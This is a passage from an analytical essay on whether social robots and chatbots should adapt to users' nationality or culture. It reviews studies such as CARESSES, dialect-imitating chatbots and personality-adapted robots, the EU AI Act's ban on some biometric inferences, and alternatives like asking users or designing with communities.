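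Pupils with more masculine values were also more likely to choose the robot. This seems to conflict with Homburg and Merkle's assumption that masculinity reduces trust in robots, although throwing a ball to a robot is not the same as trusting it. Measuring a person's values is more informative than looking up their country's average, but even the pupils' own values explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in their throws.

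### How often would a robot choose the wrong style?

The share of variation between countries determines how often a robot that goes by nationality will be wrong. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that people in two equally large countries differ in how formally they want a robot to speak, and that 10 per cent of the variation lies between the countries. Preferences in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two means are d apart, each is d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is d²/4 and

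(d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1) = 0.10.

This gives d ≈ 0.67, so the means differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a medium effect.

Suppose the robot speaks formally to everyone in one country and casually to everyone in the other. Suppose also that the formal style suits anyone on the formal side of the midpoint between the two countries' means, and the casual style suits everyone else. Each mean is 0.33 standard deviations from the midpoint, and 37 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond a point that far from its mean. About 37 per cent of users would therefore get the less suitable style, compared with 50 per cent if the robot chose at random.

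Published estimates of the real share vary. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang re-examined Hofstede's IBM data in 2005 and concluded that country explained only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers. The 2016 meta-analysis found about 20 per cent. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because one person's answer to a single question is noisy and this noise counts as variation within a country. The table applies the same calculation to these estimates and to the two shares from the cleaning-robot survey.

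| What varies | Share between countries | Difference between means, in standard deviations | Users given the less suitable style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a cleaning robot (Germany and Japan) | 1% | 0.2 | 46% |
| Answers to IBM's questions (upper estimate) | 4% | 0.4 | 42% |
| Emotional threat from a cleaning robot (Germany and Japan) | 7% | 0.6 | 39% |
| Illustrative example | 10% | 0.7 | 37% |
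| Cultural values (2016 meta-analysis) | 20% | 1.0 | 31% |

None of these estimates covers preferences for a robot's manners, for which there seems to be no published figure. The estimates for values also cover many countries, and a larger share of the variation would lie between two countries chosen for their contrast. Still, for a robot to be wrong for only one user in ten, that share would have to be about 62 per cent. For native language, the share between Germany and Japan is easily higher, which helps to explain why greeting people in their own language has better support than adjusting the robot's distance.

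The calculation counts the adaptation as a complete failure for someone just past the midpoint, although that person would hardly notice the difference. Suppose instead that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the robot's style and the user's preference, and that the robot can also use a neutral style halfway between the two countries' means. With the same illustrative numbers, average dissatisfaction is 1.00 if the robot uses the user's own country's mean, 1.11 if it uses the neutral style, and 1.44 if it uses the other country's mean.

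Choosing the right country therefore improves on the neutral robot by 0.11, while choosing the wrong one is worse than neutral by 0.33, three times as much. This ratio stays the same however far apart the countries are. It may be one reason why, in the experiment on touch with Chinese and Belgian participants, mismatched descriptions did worse than neutral ones while matched descriptions did no better. The ratio also means that a robot that assigns more than one user in four to the wrong country would do better to stay neutral.

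## When does cultural adaptation become stereotyping?

In one reported case, a CARESSES robot asked an elderly British man about the hardest thing his family had gone through in the war. The question assumes, from his age and culture, that he lived through the Second World War, that his family suffered in it and that he would like to talk about it.

A British resident in the CARESSES trial probably did live through the Second World War. Residents were 82 on average in 2019, so a typical one was about two when the war began and eight when it ended. His family may well have suffered, though he may have spent the war in Jamaica, Poland or Germany. But neither fact means he wants to talk about it. A man who lost his father in the war may never discuss it with anyone, especially a robot.

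A robot stereotypes someone when it treats a belief about a group as a fact about that person. The CARESSES designers tried to prevent this by having the robot ask users to confirm its guesses. This is part of an approach they call ADORE ("assess, do, observe, revise, evaluate"). However, Recchiuto and colleagues explain that when the robot has both a general sentence on a topic and one written for the user's culture, it gives priority to the cultural one.

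Asking for confirmation also works only if the question is harmless. An English woman who dislikes bridge is not harmed when a robot asks whether she plays. But the question about the war assumes the hardship happened, and the man is already thinking about it by the time he can object. This single anecdote shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Wrong guesses and unwelcome imitation

Users can also learn from a wrong guess that they don't fit the robot's expectations. In a sample conversation from Recchiuto and colleagues, the robot tells an Indian user about karma and then asks, "Are you Hindu?" About a fifth of people in India are not. If the user says yes, the software infers that he probably has a room for Hindu prayers at home, and the robot checks that with him too. A Muslim user can say no, but the robot has already shown him that it expects Indians to be Hindu.

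There is little evidence on how often such guesses offend people. Residents in the care-home trial gave fairly good ratings even to the robot that chose its greetings at random, so an occasional mistake may not matter much.

Better evidence comes from text chatbots that imitate how a group speaks. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a chatbot's suggestion or rely on their own memory. One chatbot used standard American English and the other used the participant's own style.

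GPT-4 had written the suggestions in advance, using real examples for African American English. The researchers had no comparable collection of queer slang, so they prompted GPT-4 to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. They kept only phrases that at least four out of five raters matched to the intended style.

The table shows which chatbot scored higher among the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the style. The numbers are standardised differences, and all are small.

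| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suggestions | Standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Own style (0.21) | Own style (0.25) |
| Sense of connection | No significant difference | Own style (0.23) |

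About 32 per cent of comments from the queer slang group were positive about the imitation, and one person liked being called "diva". But 7 per cent called the slang exaggerated and 5 per cent disrespectful. Among speakers of African American English, 3 per cent found the imitation unnatural and 1 per cent disrespectful. One speaker objected to an AI using such language, especially if its programmer was not Black.

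Offence is therefore an observed harm, at least with chatbots, although only a minority reported it. It occurred even though raters had approved the phrases. They had judged whether a phrase belonged to the style, not whether anybody would want to hear it from a machine while answering questions about a video. A drag performer's stage language is also a poor guide to how most queer people talk at work or at home. A robot that uses the most recognisable features of a group's speech will tend to produce a caricature.

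### People whom a national profile leaves out

A table of nationalities has no suitable row for someone with two nationalities or none. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is*, argue that equating culture with nationality excludes refugees and stateless people by definition, and that future robots would then serve people who are already privileged. They also point to subcultures. Manchester's culture differs from that of Leeds, and Manchester United supporters have norms and chants that Manchester City supporters do not share.

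Adapting to the nationality on a refugee's documents can be unwelcome. A Kurdish refugee from Turkey, for example, might not want a robot that has read their passport to greet them in Turkish. In *Towards Dignity-Preserving HRI*, Ghoshal and Brandão discuss the risks of robotic immigration kiosks, including what they call identity erasure. They criticise HRI research for focusing on voluntary encounters in laboratories, whereas encounters at a border can be coercive. An asylum seeker who dislikes a robot's greeting may not be free to walk away as a museum visitor would be, because they may depend on the outcome of the conversation.

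Research samples also leave people out. Mansouri and Taylor cite a criticism that most participants in such experiments are students on university campuses, so a robot's model of "Japanese culture" may mostly describe young, educated people. The CARESSES trial recruited people who identified mainly with one of three cultures, which was reasonable for a trial but provides no evidence about residents who feel equally English and Indian.

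These gaps in the data and in the robots' tables are easy to see. The claim that they harm the people concerned still rests mostly on argument, because researchers have rarely tested culturally adapted robots with refugees or people of mixed background.

### Guessing from a face, a name or an accent

A robot that does not ask people about their culture has to guess it from something else. Williams (2023) argues against such guessing and questions whether robots should represent or recognise identity characteristics, particularly race, at all. The ontological objection is that race and culture vary between places and change over time, so a stored label may describe nothing stable. The perceptual objection is that a robot may also be unable to perceive them. A camera can record skin colour or a headscarf, for example, but not how the person identifies. The practical objections concern what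 happens when people use such a robot.

Williams concludes that these concerns outweigh the good reasons for letting robots consider identity, and even asks whether robots should be able to describe people. One drawback of a strict ban is that a reception robot could not tell a nurse that "the old man by the door" needs help, since that describes his age and gender.

A robot that combs hair can hardly avoid the problem, because it has to perceive hair texture, which can act as a proxy for race. *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* (2024) suggests that such a robot should avoid explicitly considering identity and use people's stated preferences. The paper adds that following instructions can also be harmful, since a robot could help someone appropriate another group's hairstyle.

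In 2022, researchers audited a robot control system that used CLIP, a model that links images with text. They gave the robot objects with photographs of faces on them and instructions containing terms linked to common stereotypes. The robot acted out stereotypes about race and gender, and was less likely to recognise women and people of colour. It handled pictures and did not talk to anyone, so the audit did not test how this bias affects users.

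A language model can also adapt to a person's background without an explicit label. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, generated 1,000 conversations about careers, each based on an imaginary employee's age, education, job and nationality. They gave several models 18 questions from Hofstede's 2013 survey, along with either the employee's profile or the conversation. Most models changed their answers to suit the employee, especially the employee's age and education. Larger models with stronger reasoning responded more consistently to the profile and the conversation.

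Zhong and colleagues treat this change as useful adaptation, but warn that models may repeat stereotypes such as young people being "digital addicts". Their experiment cannot show whether the change was adaptation or stereotyping, because the employees were imaginary and had no values to compare with the answers. It does show that deleting nationality from a robot's prompt may not stop the robot from adapting to it. The robot's guess would also be harder to correct, because the user would have no profile entry to change.

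### Does the EU's AI Act forbid such guesses?

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, forbids some of them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. Whether a robot breaks the rule therefore depends on what it infers and from what:

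| What the robot does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers race or religion from a face | Yes |
| Infers race from a voice | Probably, if it processes the voice as biometric data |
| Infers nationality from an accent | Probably not, because nationality is not on the list |
| Infers religion from a written name or a stated nationality | No, because these are not biometric data |
| Asks the user | No |

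Ethnicity is less clear, because the ban names race but not ethnic origin. A system that infers ethnic origin from biometric data may instead fall into the Act's high-risk category, which allows its use under strict requirements. The Act also exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A greeting robot would be unlikely to qualify, since it could ask people or use a standard greeting.

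The ban would not apply when the CARESSES robot goes from "Indian" to "Are you Hindu?", because the robot starts from what users say about their culture. European data protection law would still restrict what the operator may do with the answer, because it specially protects data about religion and ethnic origin. Neither law would prevent the question about the war.

### How repetition can strengthen a stereotype

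A robot may repeat the same assumption to thousands of people. Mansouri and Taylor warn that equating culture with nationality can perpetuate stereotypes and encourage minorities to assimilate. Someone who repeatedly sees a robot bow to Japanese visitors and shake hands with Germans may come to expect the same behaviour from the visitors. A user may also find it easier to behave as the robot expects than to keep correcting it.

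Users who don't correct a robot's wrong guesses about them can also distort its data. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 users from a country fit its profile. Of the other 20, 6 correct the robot and 14 say nothing. If the software counts silence as agreement, it will record 94 of the 100 users as fitting the profile. If developers then update the profile from these records, the robot will give the stereotype more weight even though it is no more accurate.

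CARESSES reduces this risk by asking users directly, although a polite resident may still agree with the robot's guess to keep the conversation going. The claim that social robots strengthen national stereotypes in society has been argued but not tested. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs about a group before and after months of contact with such robots.

### Using culture to win compliance

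A robot can use accurate knowledge of someone's culture against them. The Manitoba robot's appeals to passers-by and the advice experiment in *When in Rome* showed that robots can influence behaviour, but nobody seems to have shown that a culturally adapted robot led people to act against their own interests.

Not all such influence is objectionable. Translating a doctor's advice into someone's own language makes them more likely to follow it because they understand it better. The robot in the invented example, by contrast, told Mrs Chen that Dr Lin had asked her to take her tablet and that her family would be glad. It appealed to authority and family because people from her country are assumed to respect both. It gave her no information about the tablet, and it may have discouraged her from asking about side effects.

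One way to tell adaptation from stereotyping is to imagine the robot explaining its reasons to the user. Few people would mind hearing "I'm speaking Cantonese because you said you prefer it", but many would object to "I mentioned your doctor because Chinese people respect hierarchy". If an appeal stops working once the user knows the reason for it, it probably depends on the user not noticing.

Nurses and salespeople also adapt their appeals, but a good nurse responds to the individual patient and can be held to account for pressuring them. A company could test different appeals on thousands of users and keep whichever produced the most compliance. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It applies a similar threshold to exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A robot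 that persuaded a care-home resident to hand over her savings could meet that threshold, but one that kept a passer-by chatting for another minute would not.

Cultural targeting may also fail. Basoah and colleagues expected speakers of African American English to rely more on the chatbot that imitated them, but these speakers relied on it slightly less.

### Should roboticists keep the concept of culture?

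These harms have led some critics to question the idea of culture that roboticists use. Ornelas and colleagues object that even a well-run comparison of, say, Germans and Japanese people doesn't isolate culture, because the two groups also live under different political and economic conditions. They think culture emerges from interactions between people, so a list of norms cannot capture it. They argue that a robot should take part in those interactions and learn from them.

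Mansouri and Taylor build on a 2014 proposal by Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee, who called for "culturally robust" robots based on the idea that culture and technology shape each other. Mansouri and Taylor give the example of a factory worker who starts to put parts near a robot's left arm because its right arm is holding a tool. After a few years, the worker and the robot have shared habits that don't come from any country's culture.

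This account suits a long working relationship better than a first meeting. A hotel robot, for example, has a few seconds to greet a guest and no shared history to learn from. Ornelas and colleagues also admit that it is hard to study a phenomenon that is more than the sum of individual interactions.

Mansouri and Taylor offer a compromise by comparing culture to hardness in materials science. Engineers can measure a metal's hardness by how deeply it dents, but rubber springs back, so they need another measure for it. Both definitions are valid, and each suits a different material. Similarly, roboticists can treat culture as a pattern of behaviour when a robot gives directions in a shopping centre, as a process when it works with the same people for years, and as a product when it dances in a public square. Mansouri and Taylor cautiously accept a role for national patterns in short encounters,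 but they object to treating "Arab", which covers people of many nationalities, as a category equivalent to "German".

They consider dropping the concept of culture from robotics, which would avoid confusion and end the habit of equating culture with nationality. They decide to keep it, mainly because the word brings engineers together with anthropologists, philosophers and other researchers who have studied culture for much longer. But they concede that it adds little to the design of assistive robots beyond what social robotics already offers. Their argument therefore supports keeping the word in research, but gives no reason to put a "culture" field in a care robot's user profile, where "Prefers to be called Mrs Smith" is more useful than "English".

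Language model researchers have also questioned fixed cultural profiles. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from China, India, Japan or the United States would. Its answers were somewhat closer to real survey answers when it reasoned first than when it only picked an option. For China, the similarity score rose from 0.60 to 0.68. When the researchers asked for a speech or blog post instead, 29 to 40 per cent of the results took no clear position. The differences in similarity were modest, but they suggest that how closely a model matches a culture depends partly on the task.

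### A heuristic or a bias?

The Genoa researchers who reviewed 95 studies call culture a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that becomes a bias only when it is rigid. They argue that a robot avoids the risk of prejudice if it treats its cultural knowledge as probabilities and revises them when it learns more.

This defence works for greetings. If a robot offers a handshake and the visitor bows, the robot can bow back and remember the preference. The mistake does little harm, and the visitor's response corrects it. The question about the war is different because it can hurt someone the first time the robot asks it, and revising the robot's beliefs afterwards doesn't undo that harm.

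Revision also requires evidence, and a robot's own profile can keep it from getting any. CARESSES gave some religious topics a probability of only 0.007 for an Indian user. As a rough illustration, suppose that this is the chance that the robot raises such a topic each time it could. Over 50 opportunities, the chance that it comes up at least once is

1 − 0.993⁵⁰ ≈ 30 per cent.

An Indian user with an unusual interest would therefore probably have to mention it first. The robot could revise its low estimate, but in practice it might never do so.

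The profile can also affect how the robot interprets a user's reactions. Bruno and colleagues want a culturally competent robot to use cultural knowledge when it recognises emotions. This could help it recognise a polite refusal. But if its profile describes English people as composed, it may classify an upset Englishman's silence as calm and keep asking him questions.

The Genoa researchers define culture as a perception of belonging, which matters only as far as people see themselves as members of a group. A person's nationality does not show whether they see themselves that way. By the researchers' own definition, then, a robot that starts from nationality is not yet using the person's culture, even if it can revise its assumptions later.

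The robot's first guess therefore has to be open to revision, but that is not enough. It also has to be harmless if wrong, and the user has to be able to see it and correct it easily.

### The culture of a "neutral" robot

A robot still has a culture after its cultural profile is removed, as the CARESSES designers recognised when they built their control robot. Somebody has to decide how loudly it talks, how close it comes and how long it waits for an answer. For example, a designer who finds a two-second silence awkward may build a robot that interrupts people who like to think before they speak.

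A robot's appearance raises the same issue. *Robotics has a race problem*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, argues that people are likely to see robots with white surfaces as White. It also argues that making robots that people would see as Black, Brown or Asian risks representing those groups as slaves, because robots have historically been associated with slavery. It proposes building robots that people would struggle to assign a race to. The premise is uncertain, though, because studies often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race at all, according to Scientific American.

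Williams (2022) considers the worry that a robot that ignores race could be harmfully "colour-blind", but judges it more dangerous for robots to reason about race. Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by testing a robot with volunteers who state their own background. These tests can show whether the robot recognises some groups' faces or speech less well, without it having to classify every user it meets.

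Standard English is not neutral either, although speakers of African American English clearly preferred the chatbot that used it. Some found that chatbot easier to understand or more professional, and one said the other chatbot sounded as if it did not know "how to speak proper English". A designer who follows such preferences gives users what they ask for, but may also reinforce the prejudice that their own way of speaking is incorrect.

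## What can a robot use instead of nationality?

A designer who leaves nationality out of a robot's user profile still has to decide how the robot should speak, how close it should come and what it should talk about. The main alternatives differ in what someone has to know beforehand, and a robot can combine them.

| Approach | What it requires | How the robot adapts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
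| Revisable first guess | Knowledge of what is common in the user's groups | Starts from the group's habits and updates them | A wrong guess can persist |
| Asking or measuring values | The user's answers | Follows the answers | Takes effort and can be intrusive |
| Personality or past behaviour | Test scores or a record of earlier meetings | Adjusts to the scores or the record | Learns slowly and stores personal data |
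| Design with the community | Time with the people who will use the robot | Follows choices made with them before it goes into use | Expensive and hard to transfer |

### A first guess that the robot can revise

Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, extend the CARESSES approach from culture to gender, age, disability and sexual orientation. They doubt that a robot can learn everything about a person from data alone, so they want it to start from existing knowledge about the person's groups. They consider Hofstede's numbers insufficient for this, because a few scores cannot describe what the word "wedding" brings to mind for an Italian, a Greek or an Indian.

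Their robot would instead use a knowledge base like that of the CARESSES robots, which stores how probable each custom is in each group. The robot would then revise these probabilities for the individual. A custom that does not exist in a group gets a probability near zero.

The paper illustrates the idea with three imaginary users and reports no test with real users. Mayra's robot has information about Sri Lanka, where she comes from, and helps her learn Italian. Michele's robot always approaches from his right because his left arm is paralysed. A supermarket robot asks Andrea, who is non-binary, how to address them. Only Mayra's robot clearly needs knowledge about a group, since Michele's uses a fact about him and the supermarket robot asks Andrea directly.

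How well a revisable guess works depends on how quickly the robot gives it up. Suppose that 70 per cent of a country's users prefer formal address, and that one user from that country rejects it four times out of four (all the numbers in this example are invented). The designer has to decide how many observations of this user the national figure is worth. If it is worth n observations, the robot's new estimate that the user wants formal address is

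(0.7n + times accepted) / (n + times offered).

The estimate falls to 50 per cent (7/14) with n = 10 and to 23 per cent (1.4/6) with n = 2.

| Weight of the national figure (n) | Estimate after one rejection | Estimate after four rejections | Rejections needed to fall below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 23% | 1 |
| 10 | 64% | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 69% | 67% | 41 |

Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior. All three robots start with a prior of 70 per cent, but how long each one relies on the stereotype depends on how much weight its designers gave that prior.

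The 70 per cent does not tell the designer which weight to choose. In one country, everybody might want formal address on seven occasions out of ten. In another, seven people out of ten might always want it and the other three never. A heavy prior suits the first country, because its users are all alike. In the second, a single rejection should almost settle the matter. In this model, users' individual rates have a standard deviation of

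√(0.7 × 0.3 / (n + 1)),

which is 14 percentage points for n = 10 and 26 for n = 2. The more people within a country differ, the lighter the prior should be. Most people probably have a fairly settled preference about how to be addressed, which favours a light one. Hofstede's country scores give only the average, so a designer would have to find out the spread from another source.

An explicit request should also count for much more than one observation. If a user says "Call me Anna" and a robot with a prior worth ten observations counts this as one rejection of formal address, it will still estimate a 64 per cent chance that she wants to be addressed formally, and will go on calling her Mrs Schmidt.

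### Blending countries during a conversation

The framework in *Don't Box Me In* keeps Hofstede's scores but treats them as "soft style indicators" that can change with every message. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises the facts, mood and communication style in the user's latest message, and picks a few countries that seem to fit.
2. For each country, the model gives two scores between 0 and 1. The first is how plausible it is that the user comes from there. The second is how natural the message would sound from someone who does.
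3. The software multiplies the two scores, scales the results so that they add up to 1, and drops countries with low weights.
4. It uses the remaining weights to average the countries' Hofstede scores.
5. The model also estimates six scores directly from the user's style, without going through a country. The software blends the two sets: final score = (1 − λ) × country average + λ × direct estimate.
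6. The final scores select instructions for the reply. At the next message, the software replaces countries that no longer fit.

Suppose two countries remain, the United States (individualism score 91) and Japan (46). The model rates both as equally plausible origins for the user, but gives the message a naturalness rating of 0.8 for an American user and 0.4 for a Japanese user. The weights are then two thirds and one third, and the weighted average is 76. If the direct estimate is 50 and λ is 0.5, the final score is 63. That counts as medium, so the reply should balance personal benefit against the effect on the relationship. Using the American score alone, the model would have stressed personal choice.

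The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, except that the model uses the latest message twice, once to estimate where the user comes from and again to estimate how natural the message sounds. If a message favours the United States over Japan by two to one, counting it twice makes that four to one, and the American weight rises from 67 to 80 per cent. The framework may therefore give a country more weight than the conversation justifies.

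The researchers first tested the framework on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of 450 role-played conversations in which the characters have goals to achieve. With a small Qwen model, the framework raised the overall rating from 3.56 to 3.80 and the rating for achieving goals from 7.39 to 7.93 out of 10. The best competing method, which requires extra training, reached 3.75 and 7.91. Without the cultural component, the framework's overall rating was 3.61, but that version lacked both the country profiles and the direct estimate of style, so the result doesn't show whether Hofstede's scores helped.

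A second benchmark, CEDAR, asks which of 14 emotions fits a situation according to the norms associated with each of seven languages. It gives a better idea of how much blending adds:

| Method | Gemma model, with images | Gemma model, text only | Qwen model, with images | Qwen model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.0 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| Best role-play prompt | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
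| Closest single country | 35.0 | 41.2 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Blend | 37.6 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 41.8 |

The blend beat the closest single country every time, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, but using that one country already gave most of the improvement over no adaptation.

The paper reports no human participants. In SOTOPIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the other character and GPT-4o gave the ratings, so the results do not show whether people would find the replies more fitting.

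In 70 per cent of the SOTOPIA conversations, the country with the highest weight changed more than twice. A person's country of origin stays the same during a conversation, so the framework seems to be tracking how the person is talking at the moment. That is useful, but the software may not need countries to do it. A designer could set λ to 1 and use only the direct estimate, or describe the user's style in plain words without Hofstede's dimensions. Either option would also avoid having a model guess where someone comes from.

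### Asking people what they want

A robot can ask "What would you like me to call you?" and get an answer in a few seconds. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call this customisation because the user sets the robot's behaviour. They distinguish it from what a robot infers about someone by itself. Customisation is easier than inference for the user to understand and control, but it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge to change the settings. A person with dementia may be unable to answer, and a hotel guest will not want to answer twenty questions before checking in.

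Questions about the robot's behaviour are usually less intrusive than questions about the user's identity. The robot can act on the answer to "Shall I stay a little farther away?", which reveals little about the person. The answer to "What is your religion?" is much more personal and may still not indicate what the robot should do.

Researchers can also measure a person's cultural values directly. In *How does culture shape the perception of social robots?*, Lapomarda, Barco and Datteri recommend CVSCALE, a 26-question survey that measures five of Hofstede's dimensions in individuals. Researchers can also use it to group people with similar values, whatever their nationality. A 2022 study led by Nicolas Spatola used CVSCALE in an experiment with 270 people from different cultures. Participants who held more collectivist values, or were more accepting of unequal power, tended more strongly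 to attribute emotions and intentions to robots.

This finding is about how people see robots, so a designer can't tell from it how a robot should treat them. Using an individual's score avoids the ecological fallacy, but the designer still has to decide how a value should affect the robot's behaviour, as with a country score.

Even people's own answers about their general values may only weakly predict which values matter to them in a particular situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a general questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53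 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Part of the reason is that priorities depend on the topic. On law and social justice, participants put conformity ahead of making their own choices, but on personal life decisions they did the reverse. A language model translated participants' rankings into Schwartz's ten values, which may have added errors and lowered the score. Even so, a robot that knew someone's general values would have known little about what they wanted in a particular situation.

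A language model's predictions of a user's answers can't replace asking the user. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares two language models' predictions with real answers to the European Social Survey. For questions about social values, the correlation between predicted and real answers within a country was practically zero (between −0.006 and −0.016). A simple statistical model using people's age, gender, education, income and political position averaged 0.21 across the survey's questions.

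Information about groups can still complement information about the individual. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tests how well a model predicts people's answers from their demographic traits and from written descriptions of their values. Single demographic traits mostly did not improve predictions significantly, although politics and religion helped on one set of opinion questions. Combining the descriptions with demographic traits worked at least as well as using either alone. So a robot that knows something about an individual may not have to discard what it knows about their group, as long as it can ignore that knowledge when it is irrelevant.

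### Personality and past behaviour

Personality varies widely within every country, so it offers a way to treat compatriots differently. Banna, Rahman and Tareq (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested this with a Pepper robot and 26 people aged 18 to 27 from a university community. Participants first completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then had three conversations of five to ten minutes with the robot, which used GPT-4o:

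- In the first, about robots and jobs, the robot had no information about the participant's personality.
- In the second, about robots as teachers, the prompt included the participant's five scores.
- In the third, about social media, the prompt included the scores and the robot also gestured.

With an anxious participant, for instance, the adapted robot acknowledged the person's worries about robots in the classroom and stressed what human teachers do better. Participants rated their satisfaction on eight questions, for a total score between 8 and 40. Average satisfaction rose by 4.4 points from the first conversation to the second (p = 0.02) and by another 3.8 points in the third (p = 0.05).

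But the three versions came in a fixed order, each with its own topic. Participants may have become more comfortable with the robot, or enjoyed discussing teaching and social media more than job losses. The researchers found almost no link between participants' interest in the topic and their satisfaction in the second and third conversations, but that does not rule out an effect of practice.

The study also had no mismatched version, in which the robot received somebody else's scores. Almost anyone might prefer a robot that acknowledges their worries, whatever their personality. To show that the match mattered, the researchers would have to test each of the robot's styles with participants of different personalities, as a good test of cultural matching tests each style with users from different cultures.

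The questionnaire has its own drawback, since a neuroticism score is more sensitive information than a preferred name. A robot could guess personality from conversation instead, as HiCAP does, but some of its guesses will be wrong.

A robot can also learn from a user's past behaviour, which requires no questionnaire. If a user steps back whenever the robot comes within a metre, the robot can stop farther away next time. Andriella and colleagues point out that this learning takes repeated meetings. In a short encounter, a robot can do little more than react to the situation or rely on assumptions about a group. They also warn that a lack of data at the start can push a system towards stereotypes.

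A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion about a user. After a quiet first session, it might simplify every later conversation, which gives the user little chance to show that they wanted more. Its predictions will then look accurate because its own behaviour has made them come true. Andriella and colleagues therefore want outside checks on whether a robot still allows for behaviour that contradicts its picture of the user. As a simple precaution, the robot could occasionally offer something different.

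The longer a robot learns, the more it stores about someone's voice, movements, routines and moods. Deleting old records protects privacy and stops the robot from relying on outdated information when the person has changed. When a care home gives the robot to another resident, staff should reset what it has learned. Otherwise the robot will still be adapted to the previous resident, which is no more justified than adapting it to a national stereotype.

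### Designing with the people who will use the robot

A designer can also work with a community before deciding what the robot should do. Louie, Björling and colleagues (2022) did this for robots that help children in the United States learn English. In *Designing for culturally responsive social robots*, they argue that designers should treat children, parents and teachers as experts on their own culture, use methods that do not depend on fluent English, and let children try a robot before asking what they think of it.

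They illustrate each principle with a study. In the first, they surveyed and interviewed 95 pupils from 17 language backgrounds, 39 parents and 8 school staff, with interpreters for some parents. Many pupils and parents chose NAO from pictures of six robots, while some found a furry dragon scary. Many Chinese parents wanted a learning tool, not a toy, and some Spanish-speaking parents hoped a robot would also support their children emotionally.

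In the second study, Chinese-speaking children aged 6 to 17 at a summer camp designed a face and built a body for a robot. All the designs looked human but otherwise varied greatly, even though the children shared a language. Some children asked whether the robot could give responses other than "Thank you!". In the third study, 24 Spanish-speaking pupils in groups of three discussed a story with a NAO robot. They were more talkative afterwards, when the researchers asked how to improve the robot, than they had been with the robot.

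These studies show that children can contribute to a robot's design and that taking part may encourage them to talk. None of the studies compared the resulting robot with one designed without the children, so they don't establish whether it teaches English better.

Matthias Rehm and his colleagues in Denmark took the local approach further. In *Developing a New Brand of Culturally-Aware Personal Robots* (2018), they conclude that national culture is too general to be useful for such robots. They start instead from local practices, the things a particular group of people has learned to do together. Their example is a residence for people with acquired brain damage.

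Rehm and Krummheuer (2024), in *When a notification at the right time is not enough*, describe a reminder robot they developed with a woman with a traumatic brain injury and her carers. A message at the right moment, which is how designers often think of a reminder, can be too demanding for someone with a memory injury. The researchers found that reminding involves a series of interactions between several people and devices, at different times and places. Neither Denmark's power distance score nor a personality test could have revealed this.

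But local design takes a lot of work. Louie and colleagues consulted 142 people in their first study alone, largely to learn what kind of robot they wanted. A robot made with one woman and her carers may suit nobody else, and even one made for a whole residence can become outdated when residents and staff change. Local design makes most sense where the same people will use a robot for a long time and a poor fit could do harm. An airport or a hotel has no stable community to design with, although its staff may know a lot about what visitors ask for.

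### Does culture add anything to personalisation?

No published study appears to compare a robot that adapts only to culture with one that adapts only to the individual. The CARESSES care-home trial came closest, because both of its robots adapted to the individual and only one had cultural knowledge. However, the trial was small and its control robot was not neutral.

A better experiment would cross the two kinds of adaptation:

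| | Does not learn about the user | Learns about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral start | Neutral robot | Personalised robot |
| Start based on the user's culture | Cultural robot | Combined robot |

All four robots should have the same functions and speak the same amount. Each participant would meet one version repeatedly over several weeks. At every meeting, researchers would record how often the participant corrected the robot, how comfortable they felt and whether the robot helped them with a task.

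Comparing the cultural robot with the personalised one would show which kind of adaptation works better alone. Comparing the combined robot with the personalised one would show whether culture adds anything to personalisation. If culture is a useful first guess, the combined robot should do better at the first few meetings, and its lead should shrink as both robots learn. In the example of formal address, the cultural guess suits 70 per cent of users at the first meeting and a random choice suits 50 per cent, but the advantage disappears once both robots have asked users which form they prefer.

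The participants should include immigrants and people with more than one nationality, because starting from a cultural profile could slow the robot's adaptation to users who do not fit it. An average over typical users would hide this. To detect a difference as small as the one in residents' ratings of the CARESSES robots, researchers would need about 144 people for each of the four versions, or 576 in all.

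Researchers could also test Hofstede's model by adding a second combined robot. One would base its first guess on his country scores, and the other on a short survey of how people in the country like to be treated. If the two did equally well, designers could at least use the scores and skip the survey.
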